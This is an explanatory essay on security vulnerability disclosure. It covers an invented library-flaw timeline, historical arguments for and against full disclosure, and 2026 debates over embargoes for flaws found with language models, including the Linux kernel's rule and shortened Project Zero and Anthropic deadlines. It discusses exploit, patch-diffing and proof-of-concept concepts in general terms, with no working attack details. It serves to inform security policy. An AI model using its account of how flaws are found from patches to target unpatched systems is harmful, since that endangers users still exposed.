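# Disclosure and embargo rules for security flaws, exploits and tests of AI hacking ability

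## What a security flaw goes through, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security, for example by reading private files or taking control of the machine. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the people who can repair the flaw about it and, in most cases, eventually telling the public. The practice needs rules because the information an engineer needs to repair a flaw also saves an attacker the work of finding it. Security researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about how much to publish and when. Some favour publishing everything immediately, some prefer a private report followed by publication at a deadline, and others want lasting restrictions on the most dangerous details. The argument now extends to hacking competitions and to tests of how well AI systems can break into computers.

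### The parties

The finder discovers the flaw. The vendor maintains the affected product; for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the vendor may be a few volunteers. Many products contain other people's code, so a flaw in one small component can end up in hundreds of products. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, calls the supplier of a component the upstream vendor and the company that builds it into another product the downstream vendor. Distributors, who package open-source programs into complete operating systems, are downstream vendors. Users then have to install the repair. Attackers range from state agencies to people who can only run a tool that someone else wrote.

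Coordinators help when a finder cannot reach a vendor, when the two disagree, or when too many vendors share the same flaw. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, provides a similar service through its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which aims for the agency, vendor and finder to publish at the same time. In the European Union, according to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the NIS2 directive assigns the task to national response teams, who are to contact affected vendors, assist people who report flaws, and negotiate when to publish. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adds that one organisation often plays several parts. For example, a cloud provider is both the vendor of its service and the party that installs the repair.

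### One flaw, with dates

Real cases seldom come with a full set of dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched open, machine-readable records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of use by attackers. They found a public disclosure date for 98% of the vulnerabilities and a patch date for 15.7%. They found no dates for when a vendor received or acknowledged a report. The case that follows is therefore invented.

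Foldaway is a free library for unpacking compressed archives. Three volunteers maintain it, several distributors ship it inside their operating systems, and a hospital runs one of those systems on its servers. Since a 2023 release, the library has used the file name length declared in an archive without checking it, and a false length makes it write into memory used for something else.

The letters in the table follow CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction*, which describes a vulnerability with six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows (V), a fix is ready (F), users have deployed it (D), the public knows (P), an exploit is public (X), and anyone has observed attacks (A). A lowercase letter means no and a capital means yes. The vendor must know about a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and the fix must be ready before users can deploy it, so the first three facts allow only four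 combinations. The other three vary freely, which gives eight combinations and a total of 4 × 8 = 32 states.

| Date (2026) | Event | State | Who knows | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Finder discovers the flaw | vfdpxa | The finder | All users, to anyone else who has found it |
| 4 March | Private report | Vfdpxa | Also the three maintainers | As before |
| 13 March | Maintainers confirm the flaw | Vfdpxa | As before | As before |
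| 10 April | Patch ready | VFdpxa | As before | As before |
| 20 April | Maintainers alert distributors in confidence | VFdpxa | Also the distributors' security staff | All users, now to a leak as well |
| 27 April | Release of patch and advisory | VFdPxa | The public knows of the flaw; readers of the patch know its location | Users without the patch, to anyone who studies it |
| 11 May | A distributor observes a first attack | VFdPxA | At least one attacker has a private exploit | Users without the patch, to that attacker |
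| 18 May | Hospital installs the patch | VFDPxA (for the hospital) | As before | The remaining users |
| 27 May | Finder publishes all details | VFDPXA (for the hospital) | Anyone who reads the account | The remaining users, to less skilled attackers too |

On 2 March the finder feeds the library malformed archives until one crashes it, then trims that archive to the smallest file that still causes the crash. That file is a proof of concept, an input or short program that shows a vulnerability is real, often only by causing a crash. An exploit goes further and uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. Until the fix comes out on 27 April, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that its vendor does not know about or has not fixed.

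The hospital's servers have been vulnerable since 2023, so the discovery alone leaves it no worse off. The danger depends on whether someone else has found the same flaw, which researchers call rediscovery. FIRST defines exposure as the time from discovery until nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, which is 77 days for the hospital. If an attacker found the flaw in 2024, the true exposure is far longer, and the finder and the maintainers may never know.

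The maintainers answer on 6 March. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, suggests sending a first reply in two to three business days. The agencies also recommend keeping vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The maintainers take another week to confirm the flaw. Many reports are too vague to reproduce, but the crashing file spares the maintainers most of that difficulty.

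They then write the patch in private. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* explains that an observant attacker who sees a patch being tested in public may exploit the flaw before the release. But fewer people review a private patch, so it may fail to close the hole or may break something else. The finder can partly make up for this by checking the patch before release, as CISA recommends.

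On 20 April the maintainers write to the distributors under embargo, an agreed or imposed period in which nobody may publish the details. The distributors can use the week to test the patch on their own systems and prepare packages, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for them after the release. However, each added recipient could leak the details. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, does not share its reports with third parties by default because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

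The patch and the advisory, a notice telling users what is wrong and what to install, come out together on 27 April. Vendors often release the patch first. According to *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the vendor's fix preceded its disclosure in 242 cases (77.56% of those in the study), by 16.63 days on average, and followed it in seven. The gap does little harm when the vendor runs the software itself, as with an online service, and can install the fix before anyone hears of the flaw. For a library like Foldaway, it would give attackers two weeks to study the patch while users had no particular reason to hurry to install it.

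From the release onwards the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is public but not yet patched everywhere. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and users having it installed. For the hospital, it is 21 days. Other users will take longer, and some will never update. For this reason CERT/CC, which first treated deployment as a single fact about the whole case, now intends to record it separately for each organisation.

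The attack of 11 May falls inside the gap. The attacker has developed an exploit and kept it private, so a becomes A while x stays lowercase. Published exploits and actual attacks are easy to confuse, and mixing them up can spoil a data set. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one of their collectors had recorded the publication of exploits as actual exploitation, which produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

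On 27 May the finder publishes the full account, including the crashing file. This might never have happened if the finder had reported the flaw through a bug bounty, a scheme in which vendors pay for reports. Most such schemes let the vendor decide whether to publish at all, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). FIRST defines a disclosure as any occasion when someone gives vulnerability information to a party not believed to have it already. By that definition, the Foldaway flaw was disclosed four times, on 4 March, 20 April, 27 April and 27 May, each time to a wider audience.

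### A scale of detail

The disclosures also differed in how much detail they gave. The least anyone can disclose is that a flaw exists somewhere in, for example, the software hospitals use. This lets hospitals keep staff available for an urgent update but gives attackers almost no information, because all complex software has flaws.

Naming the product gives both the hospital and the attacker more to work with. The hospital can look up which of its servers run Foldaway and perhaps disconnect some of them, while the attacker knows which software to search. Google Project Zero considers this risk small. In a trial that began in 2025, it announces that it has filed a report within a week of filing it. Its example of a harmless announcement is one about a flaw in the Android media server, which is a large piece of software. A flaw would be much easier to find in a library of a few hundred lines,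 so the risk of naming a product arguably depends on how much code there is to search.

Knowing where the flaw is in the code lets maintainers of similar libraries check whether they made the same mistake, and lets outside reviewers judge whether the patch addresses the cause. It also saves the attacker from having to search for the flaw. Instructions for triggering the flaw, usually a proof of concept, let the hospital test whether its servers are vulnerable and whether the patch has worked, and let security companies write rules that detect attempts to exploit it. They also give the attacker a starting point, though how good a starting point is disputed. Google Project Zero maintains that almost all its proofs of concept need substantial further work before they can be used in an attack, since a modern attack usually chains several flaws together and the team typically publishes one of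 them. CERT/CC uses a lower threshold and counts an exploit as public once someone has posted proof-of-concept code on a widely available site.

A working exploit settles arguments about whether a flaw is serious, and engineers can study which protections it got past. But an attacker who has it only needs to choose a target. The most developed form of an exploit is a tool that automates the attack. A large hospital group could use one to check thousands of its own machines in an afternoon, but a person with no particular skill could also use it to attack as many machines belonging to others.

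Vendors cannot choose freely among these levels once they release a patch. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Foldaway, find the few changed lines that now check the length of a file name, and easily infer what happened without the check. The comparison is harder for commercial products whose source code is secret, but specialists can compare the compiled programs. A patch therefore reveals where the flaw is, however little the advisory contains. So Google Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to a public disclosure, even when nothing identifies the change as a security fix. FIRST also warns vendors that one vendor's fix can expose the same flaw in products that other vendors have not yet repaired.

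### Identifiers, ratings, contests and tests

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a standard label, made up of a year and a number, that people use to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and the vendor, if it is one of them, usually has the first opportunity. They can assign an identifier during an embargo, and must publish its record within 72 hours of disclosing the identifier. The record must name at least one affected product and, where known, the type or cause of the flaw, but need not explain how to trigger the flaw. The programme does not require any particular disclosure policy.

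Severity ratings help people decide what to repair first. The most common, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores a flaw from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. A hospital cannot tell from a high score whether the affected server matters to its patients. CISA recommends that vendors also use a decision aid called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization to rank the reports they receive.

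In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players break into systems the organisers have prepared and prove it by reading a secret string, the flag. Afterwards, many players publish write-ups that explain how they solved a task, and newcomers learn from them.

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system finds or exploits vulnerabilities or attacks networks. Its designers may borrow tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests or recreate real past flaws. They then have to decide whether to publish the tasks, the solutions and the records of the AI system's actions.

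### What secrecy is for

Details let other people repair a flaw, reproduce a finding and criticise it. If the finder had published only a severity rating for Foldaway, nobody outside could have shown that the rating was too high or the patch incomplete. The same details can also give attackers uplift, which is whatever a publication or tool lets them do beyond what they could have done without it. Uplift depends on the reader and on what is already public. The finder's account of 27 May gives little uplift to the attacker of 11 May, who already had an exploit, but a good deal to someone who cannot read a patch.

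An embargo on a real vulnerability protects users, and the case for it weakens as they install the fix. An embargo on contest solutions keeps the competition fair. A leak could make the rankings wrong, so the solutions need to stay secret only until the contest ends. Test authors withhold answers because published solutions can enter the training data of later AI systems and make their scores overstate their ability, a problem called contamination. These answers need to stay secret for as long as anyone wants to use the test, which may be years.

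The disclosure system mostly doesn't cover flaws planted for a contest or test. The CVE Program forbids assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities built in deliberately for education or research, and FIRST sees no need for coordination when a flaw affects no users. FIRST's exceptions include flaws that could also exist in a similar product and flaws that represent a new class of weakness. If a contest task or AI test relies on an unrepaired flaw in a real product, the flaw already affects users, and whoever wrote the task or test has the same duty as any other finder to report it to the vendor. They may still want to keep the solution secret after users have the patch, to protect the test.

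## The case for publishing at once

Under full disclosure, the finder of the Foldaway flaw would have published everything on 2 March, including the crashing file, and the three maintainers would have read it at the same time as everyone else. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010), a statement by members of Google's security team, defines the practice as giving everyone the full details simultaneously. Supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can protect themselves only if someone tells them, that vendors repair flaws faster under public pressure, and that secrecy protects a vendor's reputation more than it protects users.

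### From locks to mailing lists

The argument that attackers already know about flaws is older than computers. In the early 1850s the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks by Bramah and Chubb, two respected English makers, and people argued over whether to discuss such methods openly. Hobbs and George Dodd answered in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than locksmiths could teach them. On that view, secrecy only prevents owners from learning that their locks are weak.

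George Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* complicates the case for publishing at once. It says the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained Hobbs's lock-picking method nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people knew that, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". According to the treatise, Hobbs then taught the method to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and dexterity to use it. So a method could be in print for nearly twenty years without reaching most of the people who would misuse it, until a famous demonstration drew their attention.

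In computing, security flaws were at first usually kept secret. Schneier (2001) recounts in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that after 1988 researchers sent their findings to CERT, which alerted the vendors and published only once a fix existed. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish. Frustrated researchers began posting their findings on public mailing lists, the best known being Bugtraq.

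Schneier's *Crypto-Gram* of September 2000 had already introduced the "window of exposure", which gives both sides a common measure. The window is the area under a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. The danger rises when somebody discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. It falls after the patch but never reaches zero, because some users don't install patches. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the curve low, while supporters of publication accept a higher peak in the hope of bringing the danger down sooner.

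### The four premises

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only as long as attackers don't know about it. Schneier wrote that attackers had sometimes known of flaws for months or years before the vendor did. Evans and colleagues wrote that attackers, using the same tools as honest researchers, often rediscovered flaws while vendors delayed. None of them gave a rate, though the argument depends on how often this happens. It also matters how many attackers know. If one intelligence agency has a private exploit, publication may take away its advantage, but it also reveals the flaw to thousands of people who had never heard of it.

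The premise about users is easier to defend. The hospital in the Foldaway case did not know for eight weeks, from 2 March to 27 April, that its servers were vulnerable. With a warning, it could have refused archives from outside or unpacked them on an isolated machine. Evans and colleagues list similar measures, such as disabling a service or restricting access to it, and add that keeping people uninformed about a critical flaw for longer than about 60 days is rarely in their interest. But a warning helps only if someone reads it and acts on it, so a clinic with no security staff would face the additional attackers without getting the benefit.

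Schneier argued that researchers must publish details to put pressure on vendors. If a researcher describes a flaw vaguely, the vendor can deny it, and if they publish the science without code, the vendor can call it theoretical. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's HDCP video encryption but withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and buyers could only choose whom to trust. Schneier also considered demonstration code the only way to verify that a patch works.

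His evidence that pressure had worked was that he had watched the industry become more responsive over about eight years, but much else changed in that time too. Later researchers have measured repair times directly. The premise also depends on the vendor being able to repair the flaw but unwilling to do so. Public anger doesn't give Foldaway's three volunteers more free time to work on repairs.

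Schneier thought vendors found it much easier to suppress information than to fix their products, because they weren't legally liable for the damage. He acknowledged that some researchers publish to get their names in the newspaper or to sell security products, but added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad. The same reasoning applies to a vendor's argument for secrecy.

Schneier's own recommendations were milder than the label suggests. He wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. He called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. If the aim is to make vendors act, a credible threat to publish may work as well as publishing on the first day, and it gives a willing vendor time to finish a fix. Supporters of publishing without notice have to rely on the other premises, above all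 the claim that attackers are already using the flaw.

### Culp's objection

The best-known attack on full disclosure is *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), by the manager of Microsoft's security response centre. It begins with five worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. All five exploited flaws for which people had widely published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms even used the published file names and exploit code. Culp used "information anarchy" to mean publishing such instructions without regard for how people would use them. He did not object to announcing a flaw once a patch existed.

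This is good evidence against the strongest version of the premise about attackers, because someone who copies the file names has plainly learned from the publication. It is weak evidence about skilled intruders who write their own exploits and keep them private. Culp also chose five cases that ended in disaster and did not say how many published exploits were never misused.

The dates weaken the case for an embargo. Vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases up to a year before. Withholding the details until the patch was ready would not have stopped any of the five worms if researchers had then published the same instructions. Culp's examples therefore support withholding exploit details even after the patch, which is a much bigger restriction than a delay.

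Culp answered the premise about users by saying that a person doesn't need to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin. An administrator usually protects a system by installing a patch, which requires knowing only which products are affected, what damage is possible and what to install. This argument is persuasive for the hospital from 27 April onwards, but not for the eight weeks before, because Culp would have published even this information only when the patch was complete. It also doesn't help an administrator who wants to check that the patch works. Culp welcomed harmless diagnostic tools, but if nobody could build a safe one, he preferred to have none.

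Culp said least about pressure on vendors. He argued that publishing exploits doesn't spur users to protect themselves, citing how few had installed the patches, but this concerns users, not vendors. He also warned that if openness led to attacks, vendors would have to "find other ways to protect their customers". Schneier took this as a threat and pointed out that Culp had not promised to fix reported flaws promptly.

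Culp did not answer the point about reputation, and his critics noticed. Raymond (2001), in *If you can't stand the heat*, called the essay a self-serving attempt to shift blame for the worms away from Microsoft's engineering. CNET, introducing an interview with Culp, observed that every widespread attack on Microsoft's software hurt the company's reputation, but also that everyone would gain if the new policies reduced attacks. Culp had compared publishing exploits to yelling "fire" in a crowded movie house, and Levy (2001) retorted that he had "missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". The retort applies to the weeks before a patch, when Culp would have left users uninformed, but not to the period afterwards, when he also wanted people to know about the flaw.

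### Language models revive the argument

In 2026 maintainers of open-source software began asking for publication and some of the people reporting flaws objected, whereas in 2001 researchers had wanted to publish and a vendor had objected. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects including the cloud platform OpenStack, started the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Researchers using large language models (LLMs) were flooding his projects with reports. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could easily find whatever one researcher had found with a model, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo.

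Stanley worried about two ways a secret could get out. One was leakage, in which people type details of a flaw into a public LLM service, its operator trains on them, and the model later helps somebody else find the flaw. Stanley's colleagues told him that new data took around six months to reach public models, much longer than his projects' maximum embargo of 90 days. Dahlman (2026) also thought the training cycle was too slow for this to be the main concern.

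The other route, parallel discovery, needs no leak. Bachmeyer (2026) called it the biggest risk, because a model that finds a flaw for an honest researcher can also find it for an attacker. He concluded that "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known". Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, supported this with evidence that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. In a later message to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer wrote that an honest second finder sends the maintainers a duplicate report, while an attacker hacks people as the maintainers keep the flaw secret.

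Willy Tarreau, a longtime developer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was already working this way. Tarreau (2026) wrote that "embargoes now play against security", since users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He merged fixes quickly and removed unneeded details from the accompanying notes. He also doubted that expensive models gave defenders any protection, because a determined attacker could run a small one several times. Coopersmith (2026) pointed to similar views among the maintainers of the kernel and of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, programs that look up internet addresses.

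Dahlman disagreed about how easily someone else would find the same flaw. He distinguished flaws that someone can find with a small model on a desktop computer from those that cost an AI company tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. He also expected models to speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, so he thought ending embargoes would interrupt maintainers without getting more fixes written.

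The sharpest opposition came from ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws. It had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. Nobody had called any of its reports a duplicate after it sent about a dozen to one major project, later identified as OpenStack. ROI AI thought public reports put maintainers under time pressure and helped attackers. When OpenStack's maintainers published one of the company's serious reports, ROI AI wrote that it would not have reported the flaw had it known the report would be made public. If many finders felt this way, a rule of immediate publication would deprive maintainers of some of the reports they most need.

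A dozen reports is a small sample, and a maintainer may have received duplicates without mentioning them. The other side's evidence is also incomplete, because duplicate reports show that two honest people found the same flaw but only suggest that attackers find it too.

In a follow-up a day after his opening message, Stanley gave three reasons for going public: maintainers flooded with reports were accidentally breaking embargoes, developers were using public LLM services to write fixes for secret flaws, and a public report would let more people help. Only the second reason directly concerns what an attacker might learn from a model. The other two are about workload, and would apply to an overwhelmed project even if nobody ever rediscovered a flaw. Stanley's conclusion was milder than his opening message. For now, he would remind colleagues to avoid embargoes "unless necessary".

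### The Linux kernel's rule

The kernel developers went further and wrote a rule. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed treating any security flaw found with ordinary AI tools as public. He also complained that reporters using a private list cannot see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Replying in the kernel thread *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) called the claim about AI-found flaws "only 99.9% true". He wanted an exception for people who had done most of the work and used the model as an aid, but he expected most reporters to believe they qualified. He had seen up to three reports of the same flaw within two days.

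Joshua Peisach objected, like the passage in Price's book, that anyone could in theory find these flaws, but publication draws a wide audience to something few people know. Tarreau answered that there had been about one duplicate a day the previous week, and that a model running on his own computer, searching the kernel's networking code for one class of flaw, had found a recently published one without a hint. This is the best evidence in either thread, but it comes from some of the most closely searched code in the world, whereas a little-used library might go unexamined for years.

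Under the Linux kernel's current *Security bugs* documentation, anyone who used AI assistance to find a flaw "must treat it as public", because several researchers find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". The rule was added to the documentation for Linux 7.1 in mid-May, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Reporters must not publish a reproducer, the kernel developers' word for a proof of concept, but should mention that they have one, and maintainers may ask for it privately.

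An older version of the kernel's rules already allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a widely available automated scan, so the new rule extends an existing exception. Other serious flaws still go to the maintainers privately. Once a fix is ready, a reporter or affected party may ask the developers to hold it back for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

This differs from full disclosure as Schneier described it. He wanted demonstration code made public to force reluctant vendors to act, but the kernel developers, who are the vendor here, need no forcing. Tarreau's reason for withholding reproducers is close to Culp's: it slows down unskilled attackers, who in his view do the most damage. The developers' text isn't entirely consistent. In one place they assume that the report goes to a public list, but elsewhere they instruct AI assistants to send only the patch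 to that list and to send the report and reproducer only to the maintainers.

Users may also learn less from a public fix when its notes are trimmed. Yves-Alexis Perez complained on oss-security that when Tarreau trims them, people who build on the kernel can miss that the fix concerns security. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that EU law would require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027. Until then, distributors who can't read every change may miss a public fix and leave their users unprotected.

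### A device that nobody can patch

Suppose the hospital also owns infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate and take commands over the network. The pumps' software is in permanent memory, and their maker has gone out of business. A researcher finds that a malformed command can change the rate. Schneier thought it wrong to publish flaws like this one, in critical systems that nobody can easily fix and whose exploitation would cause serious harm. He gave air traffic control as an example.

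There is no vendor left to pressure, so that argument for publishing no longer applies, but the argument that users need to know is stronger. Waiting for a fix took eight weeks with Foldaway, whereas here it would mean never telling the hospital, which might use the pumps for another ten years.

If the hospital learns only the model of the pump, it can take the pumps off the network, have nurses set the rates by hand and start buying replacements. If it also learns which kind of command is dangerous, its engineers can block that command and keep the connection that carries alarms to the nurses' station. With the exact malformed command, they can test the block on a spare pump and detect attempts to get past it. A finished exploit adds little for them. Culp's aspirin argument fails at the second level of detail, because engineers can't block a command without knowing which kind is dangerous.

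Schneier's area under the curve allows a rough calculation. Say that under silence each pump carries one unit of danger a year, or 10 units over ten years. Publication multiplies the yearly danger by r. Hospitals that respond need a month to disconnect their pumps, after which the danger is zero, and a share f of hospitals never respond. The average danger per pump after publication is then

10 × r × f + (r / 12) × (1 − f).

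If few attackers knew of the flaw and publication makes the danger five times greater (r = 5), publication lowers the total only if at least 81% of hospitals respond. If most capable attackers already had it and the danger grows by only half (r = 1.5), 34% is enough. These figures are made up, and they leave out the mistakes nurses may make when setting rates by hand. Still, the outcome depends heavily on what attackers already know and on whether anyone reaches the hospitals that don't read security mailing lists.

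The amount of detail also changes r. A warning that names the pump and the command to block gives hospitals most of what they need, but a less skilled attacker would still need the malformed command itself. The finder could therefore publish the warning at once and hold back the trigger, as the kernel developers do, although hospitals then could not test their own blocks. Warning the hospitals privately first would be safer if it could work, but thousands of them own such pumps, and a secret shared that widely will probably reach an attacker before the slowest hospital has acted.

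## The case for private reporting with a deadline

Foldaway, unlike the infusion pumps, has maintainers who can repair it, and the finder told them before anyone else. Researchers call it coordinated disclosure, or sometimes responsible disclosure, when the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes later, usually by a deadline. The private report gives the vendor time to get a patch to users before most attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline keeps the vendor from delaying indefinitely, because the finder will publish then, even without a patch.

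Foldaway's maintainers had a 54-day head start. If they had ignored the 4 March report, a finder with a 90-day deadline would have published on 2 June, and the hospital would at least have learned then that it needed to protect itself. Without a deadline, the hospital might have run the vulnerable library for years while the finder waited for a reply.

For more than a decade before setting deadlines, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date. Project Zero, Google's security research team, says many fixes in that period took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. So 90 days, with an occasional short extension, was enough time to fix nearly all of the 2,131 flaws. The figures don't show how many would have been fixed as quickly without a deadline.

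The argument also depends on what attackers do in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions behind the 90-day window: that the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw, that any other finder will take time, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need a while to build an exploit from a patch. The security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks all four are now false. Anyone who sets a deadline is therefore guessing how long a repair will take and how long the flaw will stay secret.

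### Deadlines before Project Zero

In 2000, a researcher calling himself Rain Forest Puppy released RFPolicy, one of the earliest written disclosure policies. It gave vendors five working days to answer a report. A vendor could expect the finder to delay publication only if it answered and kept in touch. The repair itself could take much longer than five days.

In the same year CERT/CC, which had waited for a fix, began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. In 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a common standard that asked vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to resolve the flaw within 30. They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but withdrew it after members objected that the organisation was the wrong place for it. The international standard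 ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how vendors should receive reports and issue advisories but sets no number of days.

### Why Project Zero kept changing its rule

Google's Project Zero began in 2014 with a rule that it would publish a flaw when the vendor fixed it or after 90 days, whichever came first. Under this rule, Google published flaws in Microsoft's software in January 2015, two days before Microsoft was due to patch them. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* describes the public quarrel that followed. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer for it.

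A month later Google introduced a grace period. A vendor that expected to miss the deadline could ask for more time if it expected to have a fix within another 14 days. Google (2015) also urged all researchers to set deadlines of some kind, and the company applied its own deadlines to Chrome and Android.

Under the original rule, patching quickly also brought publication forward. If a vendor patched on day 20, the details were published around day 20, when few users had installed the patch. In 2020 the team tried "Full 90", under which it published on day 90 even if the fix came earlier. Tim Willis of Project Zero expected vendors to patch sooner to give users more time to install the update. He also wanted more thorough repairs, because vendors had too often blocked one way of triggering a flaw without fixing its cause. A fixed date also ended arguments about when a flaw counted as fixed,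 which some vendors had found unpredictable.

Project Zero had hoped vendors would write patches faster, but Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long they took. Vendors also still worried about details appearing before most users had updated. So the team set separate periods for writing a patch and for users to install it. Under this "90+30" policy, a vendor had 90 days to produce a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch. Otherwise, it published them on day 90. Details of a flaw patched on day 89 would therefore come out on day 119, while details of one patched on day 110 would come out 20 days before the patch.

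Willis acknowledged that defenders would go without the technical details for those 30 days. He presented the longer period as a starting point that most vendors could meet, and thought the team would probably move to 84+28 days in 2022. Deadlines are less likely to fall on a weekend when the number of days is divisible by seven. Instead, the team kept 90+30 until November 2026.

In 2025, Project Zero began giving early notice that a report exists, but kept the same deadline. It had been studying chips and their drivers, where the company that writes a fix often isn't the one that delivers it to users. A chip maker may have a patch ready for months before phone makers include it in an update. Willis (2025) called this delay the upstream patch gap and hoped the notices would prompt phone makers to ask about the fix. The notices contain little detail. One entry in Project Zero's *Reporting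 Transparency* lists Apple as the recipient, "macOS Frameworks" as the product, 30 October 2026 as the date of the report and 28 January 2027 as the deadline.

Willis acknowledged that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors who deliver their own fixes and have no phone makers or distributors to alert. But these vendors now received a minority of the team's reports, and he preferred one simple rule for everyone.

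### "Full X"

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish each flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The deadline is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. There is no longer a grace period, and the remaining exceptions are for flaws that attackers are already using (covered by a separate Google policy), flaws that others have already made public, and cases in which the vendor asks for publication.

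Like the kernel developers, Silvanovich argues that different parties using language models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. She adds that models help attackers work faster, so a secret flaw endangers users more than it did a year earlier. Attackers can also use models to work out a flaw from its patch, so quickly that she assumes no delay between patch and exploit, which she calls reasonable though imperfect. On that assumption, withholding details for 30 days after a patch protects hardly anyone and may lead users to believe wrongly that the flaw is still secret.

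Her other reason is workload, because the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, it often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. This is hard to settle when the code runs on the vendor's servers or the vendor has temporarily switched off the vulnerable feature instead of patching it. The team will still record whether a fix exists, but this no longer affects the date, so a computer can apply the rule.

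These reasons conflict somewhat. If attackers can read a patch on the day it comes out, the obvious time to publish the details is that same day, when defenders could use them too. Instead, if a vendor patches on day 20, the details now stay private for another 70 days, which by Silvanovich's own account offers little protection. The argument about patches justifies dropping the extra 30 days, but the main reason for a fixed date is that nobody has to negotiate it. A shorter deadline reduces the delay between patch and publication, and with a 30-day deadline the same vendor would get only ten days.

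The shorter deadline also weakens Project Zero's older argument that publishing an unpatched flaw gave attackers little in the short term, partly because it happened so rarely and partly because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skilled effort. Vendors now have a third of the time to fix many more flaws, so the team will probably publish unpatched flaws more often unless vendors speed up a great deal. And if models have made exploits easy to write, the effort is no longer much of a barrier. The case for 30 days can therefore no longer rest on publication being harmless, and has to be that secrecy has lost most of its value.

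### Anthropic, OpenAI and other finders

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a similar change three days after Project Zero. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its deadline falls from 90 days to 30 if the severity is high or critical, and to 45 otherwise. Earlier reports keep the old deadline, so a serious flaw reported on 31 December 2026 can stay private until 31 March, while one reported a day later is due for publication on 31 January. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reason as Silvanovich, and adds that models can now help write the fixes.

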